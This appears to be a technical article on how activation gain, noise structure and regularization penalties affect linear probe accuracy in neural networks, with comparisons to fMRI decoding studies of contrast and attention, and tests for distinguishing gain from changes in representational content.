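The size of the activations can also raise or lower a probe's accuracy. A property may be easier to decode at layer 20 than at layer 5 because layer 20 has larger activations that distinguish the same inputs along the same directions, not because it represents the property better. The effect of size depends on how the noise changes as the signal grows, and we can calculate d-prime for each case.

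### Gain and noise

Let Δ be the distance between the class means along the readout direction and σ the within-class standard deviation, so that d′ = Δ/σ. If a gain g multiplies the signal, the distance becomes gΔ. The noise may then behave in one of three simple ways:

- It keeps the same size, like scanner noise that enters after the brain has responded. Then d′ becomes gΔ/σ and grows by a factor of g.
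- Its variance grows in proportion to the mean, as it roughly does for counts of a neuron's spikes. The standard deviation grows by √g, so d′ grows by g/√g = √g.
- It grows by the same factor as the signal. Then g cancels and d′ does not change.

Starting from a d′ of 1, which allows 69% accuracy, a gain of 2 gives:

| Noise | New d-prime | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2 | 84% |
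| Variance grows with the mean | 1.41 | 76% |
| Grows with the signal | 1 | 69% |

Real recordings usually contain a mixture. If some noise enters before the gain, with standard deviation σ_b, and some after it, with standard deviation σ_a, then

d′ = gΔ / √(g²σ_b² + σ_a²).

With Δ = 1 and both variances equal to 0.5, accuracy is 69% at g = 1, 74% at g = 2 and 76% at g = 10. Accuracy cannot exceed about 76% because d′ never exceeds Δ/σ_b. Extra amplitude therefore helps most when the measurement noise is large.

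A trained network without random components belongs in the last row of the table. Its within-class spread comes from differences between inputs, and a gain on the whole activation multiplies that spread too. If every activation doubles, a probe with half the weights gives exactly the same scores. (Distances between activations do double, which matters for similarity analysis.)

The result also holds for an axis-wise gain, as long as no unit's gain is zero. If G is the diagonal matrix of these gains, the class difference becomes GΔ, with Δ now a vector, and the covariance becomes GΣG. The best d′² is then

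(GΔ)ᵀ(GΣG)⁻¹(GΔ) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

the same as before. The best weights do change, so a probe trained before the gain may fail after it. Tests that separate gain from content make use of this.

Probe accuracy can rise when only part of the activation grows. Suppose a layer writes a property into the residual stream twice as strongly, while everything else in the stream stays the same. The difference between the classes doubles while the spread within each class stays the same, so d′ doubles. The property has become more prominent, which is a real change in the representation.

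### Gain that varies from item to item

Gain may also vary between inputs, for example if a person is more alert on some trials. Suppose unit 1 has a mean response of 11 to class A and 9 to class B, unit 2 has the reverse, and each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of √2. A probe can reach 76% accuracy from unit 1 alone and 84% from the difference between the units.

If a random gain with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 multiplies the mean responses on each trial, accuracy from unit 1 falls to 66%, because a response of 10 could mean class A with a low gain or class B with a high one. Accuracy from the difference between the two units' responses stays at 84%, because the gain moves both up and down together and subtracting one from the other removes most of that movement.

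Multiplying the whole activation h by a positive gain doesn't change the decisions of a probe without a bias, because they depend only on the sign of w·h. A probe with a bias compares w·h with a fixed threshold, so a change in gain can move an example across that threshold.

### Gain that differs between classes

If one class has larger activations than the other, the activation norm alone can predict the label. Suppose both classes' activations come from the same distribution, with mean vector m, but are multiplied by g_A in class A and g_B in class B. The class means are then g_A m and g_B m, which differ by (g_A − g_B)m. A linear probe can detect this difference by projecting activations onto m.

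For example, suppose activations along m have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a gain of 1.2, which raises its mean to 12 and its standard deviation to 1.2. A threshold near 10.9 then classifies 82% of examples correctly, even though the two classes have the same distribution of directions. If m were zero, the class means would be equal and a linear probe could not use the gain in this way.

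The simplest check is to train a classifier on the norm alone, or to include the norm among the nuisance variables, as *Learning to Read Out* does. Researchers can also divide each activation by its norm before training the probe. Subtracting the overall mean from every activation does not help, because it leaves the difference between the class means unchanged.

### Why scale matters to a penalized probe

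In principle, a uniform gain has no effect on a network probe, because the probe can shrink its weights to compensate. In practice, most probes have a penalty on the size of their weights, and the penalty treats large and small weights differently. A ridge probe minimizes

Σ (w·h + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the label and λ is the strength of the penalty. Multiply every activation by g and write v = gw. The score w·(gh) + b equals v·h + b, and ‖w‖² equals ‖v‖²/g², so the probe now minimizes

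Σ (v·h + b − y)² + (λ/g²)‖v‖².

Scaling the activations by g with a penalty of λ therefore gives the same predictions as leaving them unscaled with a penalty of λ/g². Making the activations 10 times larger has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times smaller. The same is true of logistic regression, because its loss also depends on the weights only through w·h + b.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula that shows which directions the penalty affects. Along each principal component of the activations, the ridge probe's weight is

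w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between the activation and the target along that component, s² is the variance of the activation and n is the number of examples. Compared with a probe without a penalty, the weight shrinks by a factor of s²/(s² + λ/n). If λ/n is 1, a direction with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its weight and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 1%.

This can change accuracy a great deal. Suppose two independent coordinates carry a yes-or-no property. On the wide coordinate, the class means are 4 apart and the standard deviation is 4, so d′ is 1. On the narrow one, the means are 0.2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1, so d′ is 2. The best combination has a d′ of √5, or 87% accuracy. A ridge probe with labels of +1 and −1 gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its class difference divided by its within-class variance plus λ/n. With λ/n = 1, the results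 at different scales are:

| Activations multiplied by | d-prime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 70% |
| 10 | 2.12 | 86% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 87% |

The information is the same in every row. At small scales, the penalty almost removes the narrow coordinate, even though that coordinate is the more informative of the two.

Dropping the penalty makes the probe insensitive to scale but lets it put large weights on low-variance directions that are unrelated to the target. On a finite sample, an unrelated direction with standard deviation s still has a small chance covariance with the target, of about s·s_y/√n, where s_y is the target's standard deviation. The probe's weight on that direction is the covariance divided by the variance s², or about s_y/(s√n), which grows as s shrinks. With 8,000 examples and s_y = 1, an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 1 gets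 a typical weight of 0.011, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets 1.1.

Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years to 8,000 activations of Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The mean squared error on the training examples was 0.067 without a penalty and 0.251 with a penalty of 10,000. With 8,000 examples, 4,096 useless directions would explain about half the training variance of any target, so the lower error is weak evidence that the unpenalized probe is better. As the penalty λ grows, the weights on the directions become proportional to their covariances c with the target, so a direction with a large variance but no relation to the target still gets no weight.

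Activation scale can matter even when the researcher sets no weight penalty. If plain gradient descent starts from zero weights and stops early, the weights remain small, much as they do under a penalty. Multiplying the activations by g then has the same effect on the probe's predictions as multiplying the weights' learning rate by g².

### Comparing layers

Activations often differ in scale between a transformer's layers because the residual stream is a running sum. If the embedding and each layer's addition all had length 1 and were at right angles, the norm would be 2 after three layers and 6 after 35. The same penalty λ would then act about nine times more weakly on the later layer. With one penalty throughout, accuracy could rise with depth even if the later layers had made nothing easier to read. A fixed penalty understated the untrained DINOv3's score for the same reason.

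Networks themselves correct for scale with layer normalization, or LayerNorm. In most current language models, each attention or MLP part reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, write the basic operation as

LN(v) = √d × (v − v̄) / ‖v − v̄‖,

where d is the number of coordinates and v̄ is their mean, which is subtracted from each of them. For v = (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3, the centred vector is (−2, −1, 3) and the result is about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Doubling v or adding 5 to every coordinate gives the same result. The network usually then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned bias, both the same for every input. RMSNorm, a variant in models such as Qwen3, fixes the length without subtracting the mean.

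LayerNorm normalizes each input's activation vector separately, which removes any uniform gain. If a probe on the raw residual stream gets its accuracy from the norm, it relies on a quantity that the next attention or MLP layer does not receive directly. The norm can still have an indirect effect, because that layer adds its output to the unnormalized stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

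Normalization preserves the relative sizes of a vector's components. Shaffy and colleagues analyze a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. With suitable embeddings, the centred vector before normalization is a positive multiple of A + nC, where n is the count and A and C are fixed vectors. Without A, every positive count would normalize to the same vector, but adding A makes the vector's direction depend on the count. For example, if A is (10, 0) and C is (0, 1) in two of the dimensions, the vector lies 27 degrees from A for a count of 5 and 45 degrees from A for a count of 10, whatever its length after normalization.

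Normalized activations have the same length at every layer, apart from the learned factors, but their variance can still differ between layers. The total variance of vectors with length √d is d minus the squared length of their mean. In 4,096 dimensions, each vector has length 64. If one layer's mean vector has length 63 and another's has length 10, their total variances are 127 and 3,996, a ratio of 31. A fixed penalty would still act much more strongly on the first layer.

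### Removing scale from the penalty

One remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example with the wide and narrow coordinates, this brings accuracy to 87% at every scale. Both *Excess Separability* (2026) and *RAPTOR* (2026) standardize using means and standard deviations computed only from the training examples.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardizes activations and trains a logistic probe on each of 36 layers. Standardizing is especially important here because every layer uses the same penalty setting. Without it, the penalty falls most heavily on low-variance coordinates, which need large weights, as the formula above shows. High-variance coordinates then dominate the probe's predictions. The paper's stated reason for standardizing is that these coordinates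 would dominate the penalty. That is incorrect, but standardizing is still the right step.

Standardizing doesn't make layers fully comparable, because correlations between coordinates can leave the variances along the principal components very unequal, and in different ways at different layers. *RAPTOR* therefore also chooses the penalty by validation for each combination of model, layer and concept. The range of penalties tested has to be wide, because a tenfold difference in activation norm changes the equivalent penalty by a factor of 100.

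Shaffy and colleagues instead tied the penalty to the scale of the activations. They gave Qwen3-4B sequences of 256 items and trained ridge probes to predict how many were copies of a target item, reading the residual stream at 37 places in the network. They set

λ = λ_rel × λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix, which is the variance along the first principal component. (Their loss is an average over examples, so there is no division by n.) If the activations grow by g, λ_max grows by g² and so does the penalty, which exactly cancels the effect of the gain. The grid for λ_rel contained 0 and 33 values from 10⁻¹² to 10⁴, each about 3.2 times the one before.

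Scaling the penalty by the largest eigenvalue makes it depend on only one direction. Suppose two layers are identical except that one direction in the second has 1,000 times the largest variance in the first. The same λ_rel then penalizes all the second layer's other directions 1,000 times as much. Shaffy and colleagues chose λ_rel and the place in the network together on validation prompts, rather than relying on a single value. For all three random seeds, this selected the output of the first transformer block and λ_rel = 10⁻⁷. The probe's rounded prediction was exactly right on 66.6% of new prompts.

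Shrinking the weights is particularly harmful in tasks like this, because predictions must be within half a unit of the truth. Suppose the counts average 128 and the penalty reduces an otherwise perfect probe's weights by 1%. A true count of 100 gives a prediction of 100.28, which rounds correctly, but a true count of 10 gives 11.18, which rounds to 11. For a yes-or-no label with equally common classes, shrinking all the weights by the same percentage would change no decisions.

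The probes also needed large weights because activations for neighbouring counts were close together. In a separate sweep of penalties at the first block, accuracy peaked at 67.1% with a small penalty, where the average weight norm was 2,341. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, and removing the penalty reduced it to 63.3% and raised the norm to 3,440.

### Contrast and orientation decoding

In fMRI, where much of the noise comes from the measurement, response amplitude can affect accuracy even when the decoder is trained without a penalty. Smith, Kosillo and Williams (2011) measured this effect in *The confounding effect of response amplitude on MVPA performance measures*. (MVPA, or multi-voxel pattern analysis, is the usual name for decoding in fMRI.) They showed five people gratings tilted 45 degrees to the left or right of vertical, at five contrasts spaced evenly on a log scale from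 1% to 100%, and decoded the orientation from the fMRI responses.

Each contrast had its own scanning run, in which the two orientations alternated in 16-second blocks. Smith and colleagues discarded the first block, which left 15 of each orientation. They trained a linear support vector machine on all the voxels in V1, about 505 per person, using four fifths of a run for training and the rest for testing. The runs had no blank periods to serve as a baseline, so the researchers measured response amplitude in a separate scan on another day. The same people saw each grating for 2 seconds, with gaps of 7 to 13 seconds between gratings, and each contrast appeared 48 times.

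Decoding accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of contrast, and response amplitude rose too. Smith and colleagues plotted one against the other and fitted the curve

accuracy = 102 × amplitude^0.2,

with accuracy in percent and amplitude as the percentage change in the fMRI signal. Doubling the amplitude multiplies accuracy by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so 60% becomes 69%. Results in the later visual areas V2, V3 and V3A were similar.

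The curve is purely an empirical fit. At zero amplitude it gives 0% instead of the 50% expected from guessing, and above an amplitude of about 0.9 it exceeds 100%. Within that range, converting accuracy to d′ allows a rough comparison with the three kinds of noise. At amplitudes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the fitted accuracies are 64%, 74%, 85% and 98%, which correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, 1.3, 2.1 and 3.9. Each doubling of amplitude multiplies d′ by 1.6 to 1.9, which is between the 1.41 expected if the noise variance grows with the mean and the 2 expected if the noise is fixed. The comparison can't be more precise because there are only five data points, from a small group and two separate scans.

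Smith and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracy scores between stimuli, brain areas or people is unsafe unless the response amplitudes are similar or the researcher corrects for them. One of their examples is Kamitani and Tong's finding that orientation could be decoded more accurately from V1 than from V3. Recordings from monkeys show that neurons in V2 and V3 are also selective for orientation, but the typical fMRI response in V3 is little more than half that in V1. On the fitted curve, halving the amplitude would reduce accuracy from 80% to about 70% with no change in selectivity.

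Smith and colleagues assume that tuning width does not change with contrast. Single-neuron studies had found that a V1 neuron responds to nearly the same range of orientations at high and low contrast. If that is also true of the whole population, the brain's selectivity stayed constant while the decoder's accuracy changed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that higher contrast may activate more neurons, which would give each voxel more information about orientation even if no neuron's tuning changed. They argue that this should matter mainly at low contrast, since nearly all neurons respond at high contrast, yet accuracy kept rising at the top of the range.

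That reply makes recruitment unlikely to explain the whole effect, but information can change while tuning width stays constant. If spike counts and their variance both double, the neurons' own d′ rises by a factor of √2. Part of the gain in accuracy could therefore reflect information in the brain. Amplitude confounds the claim that selectivity increased, but testing how much information the population carries requires a different method that measures the neurons' own noise.

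### Decoding with little overall activity

Tong, Harrison and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between BOLD amplitude and pattern classification of orientation-selective activity*, also found better decoding at higher contrast, using gratings at 4%, 20% and 100%. (BOLD, or blood-oxygenation-level-dependent, is the signal that fMRI records.) The effect was larger in V1 than in V3. In a second experiment, which varied the width of the stripes, decoding was generally worse for the finest ones. In both experiments, a region's average BOLD amplitude predicted how reliable its orientation patterns were, and a simple simulation of voxels sampling orientation columns reproduced this relationship. Differences between people followed the signal-to-noise ratio of their BOLD responses, as expected from d′.

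However, other studies had decoded an orientation that people were only remembering or imagining, while activity in the visual cortex was close to its resting level. *Decoupling of BOLD amplitude and pattern classification of orientation-selective activity* (Albers and colleagues, 2018) investigated how this was possible by reanalyzing recordings from 24 people who had imagined a grating or held one in memory. The study grouped the voxels of V1, V2 and V3 by preferred orientation and compared each group's response to its preferred orientation with its response to the other orientation.

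The difference was small but reliable. It changed over time much as decoding accuracy did, and classification was more reliable where the difference was larger. Albers and colleagues suggest that the response to a visible grating has a small part that depends on orientation and a large part that comes from doing the task and is the same for every orientation. The large part is absent during memory and imagery.

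This fits the formula for d′, whose numerator is the difference between class means, not their average. Suppose the average response is 2% when people see a grating and 0.1% when they remember it, and the difference between orientations is 0.1% for seeing and 0.08% for remembering. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1% in both cases, seeing gives a d′ of 1 and an accuracy of 69%, and remembering gives a d′ of 0.8 and an accuracy of 66%. The average response is 20 times smaller for remembering, but accuracy is only 3 percentage points lower. A correction that assumes accuracy scales with the average response to the power of 0.2 would predict 38% for remembering, which is below chance.

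The three studies are compatible. Raising the contrast probably increases both the response shared by all orientations and the differences between orientations, so average amplitude is a good guide to those differences. Switching from seeing to remembering changes the two by different amounts, so average amplitude is no longer a good guide. Likewise, a large part of a network's activation vector may be common to all inputs, in which case its norm is a poor guide to how far apart the classes are.

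### Correlated noise

Accuracy also depends on how noise is correlated between units, so it can change even if the class means and the variance of every unit stay the same. For example, two units might each have a d′ of 1 and equal noise variance, with a noise correlation of ρ within each class. Their combined d′² is 2/(1 + ρ) if both respond more to class A, and 2/(1 − ρ) if one responds more to A and the other to B.

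| Noise correlation | Same preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 84% |

When two units prefer the same class, the noise they share looks like signal because it moves both units in the direction that distinguishes the classes. When they prefer opposite classes, the signal moves them apart while the noise moves them together, so the probe can reduce the noise by subtracting one unit's activation from the other's. The item-to-item gain described earlier works this way and gives its two units a noise correlation of about 0.66.

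A unit that carries no signal can still improve a probe's accuracy. Suppose unit 1 has a d′ of 1, and unit 2 responds equally to both classes but has a noise correlation of 0.9 with unit 1. The best probe gives them weights of 1 and −0.9, using unit 2 to estimate the noise in unit 1. The combined d′² is 1/(1 − 0.9²), and accuracy rises from 69% to 87%. A large probe weight therefore doesn't prove that a unit responds to the property. Emneby and colleagues trace this point to 2014 work on neuroimaging by Haufe and colleagues.

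Bejjanki, da Silveira and colleagues (2017), in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, looked for this effect in fMRI recordings from 17 people viewing faces and scenes. They used one run to label voxels as face-selective or scene-selective. From resting runs, they calculated each voxel's average correlation with the voxels of the opposite type. They then trained a classifier to distinguish faces, scenes and blank periods in a separate run. Accuracy rose steadily from the 1% of voxels with the lowest correlations to the 1% with the highest.

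The difference remained when Bejjanki and colleagues turned off the classifier's regularization, although accuracy fell overall. It also remained when they measured the correlations during the task, after removing the responses to the stimuli. But voxels with high noise correlations also tended to be more selective, so choosing voxels by their correlations partly meant choosing them by their signal. In simulations that varied noise correlations and selectivity separately, each could affect decoding.

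In a network, the equivalent of a noise correlation is the correlation between units across inputs of the same class, so it also depends on the dataset. For example, adding texts of very different lengths may make the activations of many units rise and fall together.

### Unequal spread

A gain that differs between classes changes their spread as well as their means, so d′ alone no longer determines accuracy. Suppose two class means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1. The best linear accuracy is then 69% and AUROC is 0.76. If the standard deviations are instead 0.5 and 1.32, the average variance is still 1. AUROC stays at 0.76 because it depends only on the distance between the means and the sum of the variances. But accuracy rises to 75%, because moving the threshold towards the wider class's mean classifies 92% of the narrow class and 59% of the wide one correctly.

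Averaging activations over all the tokens of each text gives shorter texts a wider spread and tends to give them larger norms. Using the same number of tokens from every text removes both differences.

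## Testing for a change in content rather than gain

Suppose a probe predicts a property more accurately in condition B than in condition A. The conditions might be two prompts given to a language model with the same texts, or two tasks a person performs on the same pictures. The analyst has to test whether B's activations are a scaled-up version of A's or whether they distinguish the inputs along different directions.

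In a network without random components, gain can't raise the best accuracy a linear probe could reach, and neither can multiplying all the activations by any other invertible matrix. In practice, a regularization penalty, limited data or measurement noise can make accuracy rise with gain, so the analyst needs a way to test for this effect.

### A doubling and a rotation

Suppose a recording has two units. In every condition, measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 on unit 1 and 0.5 on unit 2. In condition A, the classes differ only on the noisier unit. One version of condition B doubles all the mean responses. Another keeps the classes the same distance apart but rotates the difference between them by 90 degrees, onto the quieter unit. Both versions raise d′ from 1 to 2.

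| | A | B, doubled | B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | (4.5, 5) and (5.5, 5) | (9, 10) and (11, 10) | (5, 4.5) and (5, 5.5) |
| Best accuracy | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| AUROC of the best probe | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the norm alone | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy at unit length | 67% | 81% | 67% |
| AUROC of the probe trained in A | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The norm and unit-length figures are approximate. A probe trained in B is equally accurate after the doubling and after the rotation, but a probe trained in A still works well in B after the doubling and fails after the rotation.

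### Tests based on the norm

The quickest test is to train a classifier on the activation norm alone in each condition. If B is an exact multiple of A, the norms keep their order and the classifier's AUROC doesn't change. With fixed measurement noise, the AUROC may rise, as it does after the doubling. But a score at chance doesn't rule out gain. If the class means in A were (4.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 4.5), their norms would be equal, but doubling the responses would still move the classes apart and raise the probe's accuracy.

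The analyst can also divide every activation by its norm and train new probes in both conditions. If B is an exact multiple of A, the normalized activations are identical, and so is the accuracy. This is a good test of uniform gain in a network without noise. In a recording, it can give exactly the wrong answer. In the table, the doubled version of B keeps its advantage at unit length, because dividing by the norm shrinks the noise along with the signal. The rotated version loses its advantage, because only the ratio between the units remains and the noise of unit 1 now affects everything. (With thousands of units, normalization removes only one dimension of many, so this loss would usually be smaller.)

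Another approach is to compare accuracy on items from A and B with the same norm. If accuracy depends only on the size of the activations, matching should remove the difference between A and B. But the matched items may differ in other ways. Suppose norms average 10 in A and 14 in B, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. An item with a norm of 12 is one standard deviation above A's average and one below B's. If longer texts have larger norms, the matched items will tend to be long texts from A and short ones from B, and a difference in accuracy could come from length. Matching is impossible if B's norms are all larger than A's.

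Regressing out the norm, with the regression fitted in each training fold, does not fully remove the effect of gain, because gain is multiplicative and the regression removes only an additive effect of the norm. Suppose one class's activations point along (0.8, 0.6) and the other's along (0.6, 0.8), with norms from 5 to 15 in both. The regression subtracts the average direction, (0.7, 0.7), times the norm. An item of the first class with a norm of 5 becomes (0.5, −0.5), and one with a norm of 15 becomes (1.5, −1.5). The difference between the classes still grows with the norm, so a probe would still do better on large activations if the noise were fixed.

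### Controlling for confidence and norm

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tested whether linear probes on a language model's activations could detect tokens with a high loss, meaning that the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A probe might do this just by picking up the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output. Carmichael therefore calculated the rank correlation between probe scores and loss after controlling for both the highest probability in the model's output and the norm of the activation.

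For the smallest GPT-2 model, adding the controls one at a time gave these correlations:

| Controls | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.549 |
| Output confidence | 0.283 |
| Output confidence and norm | 0.282 |
| Output confidence, norm and output entropy | 0.196 |

Controlling for confidence removed almost half of the correlation, and then controlling for norm removed only another 0.001. Norm could still be related to the original score. If tokens with confident predictions also have unusual norms, the confidence control had already removed most of what norm could explain. Controlling for norm alone would show how much the two overlap. The two controls together removed an average of 57.7% of the correlation across 13 models, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of activation size either.

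Carmichael also reports that norm had a correlation of −0.002 with loss after the controls, as part of the evidence that simple activation statistics can't replace a trained probe. But norm was one of the controls, so its correlation had to be close to zero.

The controlled correlation still differed between networks. In the Pythia family of language models, it was about 0.10 for models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 for six other configurations. Confidence and a simple additive effect of norm can't explain this gap, but a multiplicative effect is harder to rule out.

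### Comparing probe directions

If B differs from A only by a uniform gain, the best probes for the two conditions have the same direction, so the angle between their weight vectors should be zero. In practice, even two probes trained on different halves of the same condition differ in direction, so the analyst has to use the angle between those two as the baseline.

A penalty can rotate the probe's weight vector even when the activations differ only in scale. In the earlier example of a wide and a narrow coordinate, with λ/n = 1, the ridge weights are proportional to (0.24, 0.20). Multiplying all the activations by 10 makes them proportional to (0.025, 1), a rotation of almost 50 degrees with no change in content.

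The angle can also be large when the two probes make nearly the same decisions, because weights on directions with little variance hardly affect the scores. It is more informative to run both probes on B's activations and correlate their scores within each class. If ρ is this correlation, and the probe trained in B is the best linear one, then

d′ of A's probe in B = ρ × d′ of B's probe in B.

The weights that maximize d′ for B are w_B = Σ⁻¹Δ, so w_A·Δ equals w_AᵀΣw_B, the covariance between the two probes' scores. The fraction of the best possible d′ that A's probe achieves is therefore the correlation between those scores. If the correlation is 0.9, A's probe loses only a tenth of the available d′, whatever the angle between the weights.

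### The transfer test

The transfer test measures this loss directly. If the same inputs appear in both conditions, the procedure is:

1. Divide the inputs into two halves, keeping related inputs together.
2. Train a probe on B's activations for the first half and calculate its AUROC on B's activations for the second half. This is the ceiling.
3. Train another probe on A's activations for the first half, and test it on the same activations as in step 2.
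4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.

AUROC matters here because gain moves the scores relative to the threshold. In the two-unit example, A's probe has its threshold at 5 on unit 1. After the doubling, both class means are far above 5, so the probe puts almost every item in the same class. Its accuracy is about 50%, but its AUROC is 0.92, equal to the ceiling.

Transfer can fall short of the ceiling under pure gain if A's probe had noisier training data. Suppose there are 100 units with independent noise, 100 training items per class, and a d′ of 1 in A and 2 in B. A simple probe uses the difference between the class means as its weights. Tested in B, it has an AUROC of about 0.88 when trained in B but 0.79 when trained in A, because the class means are estimated less precisely relative to their difference in A. The true direction is the same in both. Training on four times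 as many items in A would raise its score to match. The analyst can also add noise to B's training half until its accuracy matches A's, to get a fairer ceiling.

A gain that differs between units can also make transfer fail. In the earlier two-unit example, unit 2 carries no signal but lets the probe cancel noise in unit 1. With weights of 1 and −0.9, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95. If the network doubles unit 2's activations without adding noise, a new probe can halve the weight on unit 2 and still reach 0.95. The old probe subtracts too much, and its AUROC falls to 0.76. Failed transfer is therefore stronger evidence against a uniform gain than against one that differs between units.

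Successful transfer also doesn't prove that only the gain changed. B may keep A's direction and add a new one, in which case A's probe will do well but fall short of the ceiling. If the within-class spread shrinks while the class means stay the same, A's probe may reach the ceiling even though the signal hasn't grown.

### Attention as amplification or noise filtering

Research on attention has faced the same problem, because attending to an object often makes it easier to decode and also increases the overall response. Pratte, Ling and colleagues (2013), in *How attention extracts objects from noise*, compared two explanations. Amplification raises the response to everything in the image, including visual noise. Noise filtering reduces the effect of the visual noise while preserving the response to the object. If we leave out an exponent for nonlinear responses, their model is

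d′ = aS / √((aN_E/f)² + N_I²),

where S is the signal, N_E is the noise in the image, N_I is noise inside the visual system, a is the strength of amplification and f is the strength of filtering. For example, with S = 2 and N_I = 1:

| | No noise in the image | N_E = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| Amplification, a = 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.65 |
| Filtering, f = 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

The analyst can distinguish amplification from filtering by adding noise to the image, because amplification helps when the image is clean and filtering helps when it is noisy.

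Pratte and colleagues showed six people line drawings of faces, houses, shoes and chairs, and randomly turned 0%, 50% or 75% of the pixels black or white. In some blocks, people watched for repeated drawings. In others, they ignored the drawings and watched for particular letters in the centre of the screen. A linear classifier predicted the category of the drawings from 120 voxels in each visual area.

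Attention increased the average response by a similar amount at every noise level, but in the early areas V1 and V2 it improved decoding only when 75% of the pixels were random, as noise filtering predicts. In higher areas, including V4 and the fusiform face area, attention also improved decoding of clean drawings. More visual noise raised the average response in V1 and V2 but made decoding worse, so the average response predicted decoding accuracy poorly in those areas.

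The claim that attention did not amplify signals in V1 is less secure. Accuracy for clean drawings was about 92% with and without attention, so there was little room for improvement. Pratte and colleagues pointed out that attention didn't help at 50% noise either, where accuracy was lower. But at that noise level, the V1 data favoured no effect by a factor of 2.5, below the factor of 3 they cite as the usual threshold for substantial evidence.

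They also tested transfer by training a classifier on clean, unattended drawings and using it to decode all the other conditions. The results closely resembled those of classifiers trained separately in each condition, and the benefit of attention for very noisy drawings was still significant in V1 and V2. A new pattern, such as an abstract category signal sent back from higher areas, would not have helped this classifier, so attention had strengthened a pattern already present when people ignored the drawings.

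Location-based and object-based attention may work differently. In a behavioural experiment, *Distinct mechanisms subserve location- and object-based visual attention* found that attending to a location strengthened the signal, while attending to an object excluded external noise. In Pratte and colleagues' experiment, people switched attention between central letters and larger drawings, so both the attended location and the attended object changed.

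### Sharpening or gain

Attention might also make neurons more selective. Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues compared this idea with gain in *Attention modulates human visual responses to objects by tuning sharpening*. In their gain model, attention multiplies a neuron's response R to any object by the same factor β. In their sharpening model, it multiplies the response by β × R/R_max, where R_max is the neuron's response to its preferred object.

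Suppose β is 2 and a neuron fires 40 times a second for bodies, which it prefers, and 20 times for cars. Under gain, attention raises these rates to 80 and 40, so the ratio stays the same. Under sharpening, the rates become 80 and 20, so the ratio doubles.

Doostani and colleagues showed seventeen people superimposed pictures from two categories and had them attend to one. They modeled the fMRI pattern for each pair as a weighted sum of the patterns for its two objects shown alone. When bodies were paired with houses, the bodies' share of the total weight in the lateral occipital cortex was 0.59 when people attended to the bodies and 0.29 when they attended to the houses. For bodies and cats, which produced more similar responses, the share changed only from 0.71 to 0.59. Across all the pairs, attention shifted the weights less when the two objects had more similar patterns. This relationship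 was significant in three higher areas, marginal in a fourth and absent in V1.

In simulations, the sharpening model predicted this relationship and the gain model did not. Gain should give the same shift for every pair of objects. If attention doubles an object's contribution, that object has two thirds of the weight when people attend to it and one third when they attend to the other object, however similar the two are.

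But measurement noise could produce part of this relationship without sharpening. Noise in the patterns for single objects makes the regression underestimate the difference between the two weights, especially when the patterns are similar. Suppose the true shift is always 0.4. If the noise variance in the difference between two patterns is 1, and the signal variance is 4 for a dissimilar pair and 1 for a similar pair, the estimated shifts will be about 0.32 and 0.20. The simulation gave each neuron random noise but averaged 1,000 neurons in each voxel, so little noise remained.

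In the published reviews of the study, one reviewer noted that the experiment had no condition in which people ignored both objects, so the simulation had to assume the unattended responses. Another noted that the gain model produced no effect of attention for any pair, and suspected that the model misrepresented the gain hypothesis. Doostani and colleagues replied that their measure was the difference between two attended conditions, so a value of zero did not mean that attention had no effect.

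The objection still matters for their analysis of single voxels, which measured how much the response fell when attention moved from the preferred object to the other. If a neuron adds its responses to the two objects and attention multiplies only the response to the attended object, by β, then moving attention from bodies to cars changes the total by (β − 1)(R_body − R_car), which grows with the difference between the two responses. The simulated gain model predicted no such relationship, so it may have multiplied the response to the whole pair. The evidence against gain therefore depends on which response attention is assumed to multiply. Doostani and colleagues acknowledge that their case for sharpening is based on simulations and needs recordings from inside the human brain.

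*Selective Attention Shapes Neural Representations of Complex Auditory Scenes* applies similar reasoning to hearing. If attention only scaled neurons' responses, it should have the same effect in every type of scene. The study found that attention's effect on activity patterns varied markedly with the combination of overlapping sounds. This is evidence against a fixed gain, but not against a gain that depends on the scene.

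### Inverted encoding models

Some researchers have tried to measure tuning from fMRI with an inverted encoding model. The analyst chooses a set of hypothetical channels, each with a tuning curve centred on a different orientation, and treats each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the channels. If C contains the channel responses expected for the training stimuli and W contains the weights, the voxel responses are

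V = WC.

Regression on the training data gives the weights, W. The analyst then applies the inverse of W to new voxel responses to recover the channel responses, which form a curve that peaks near the orientation the person saw. A narrower curve in condition B may not mean that tuning is sharper.

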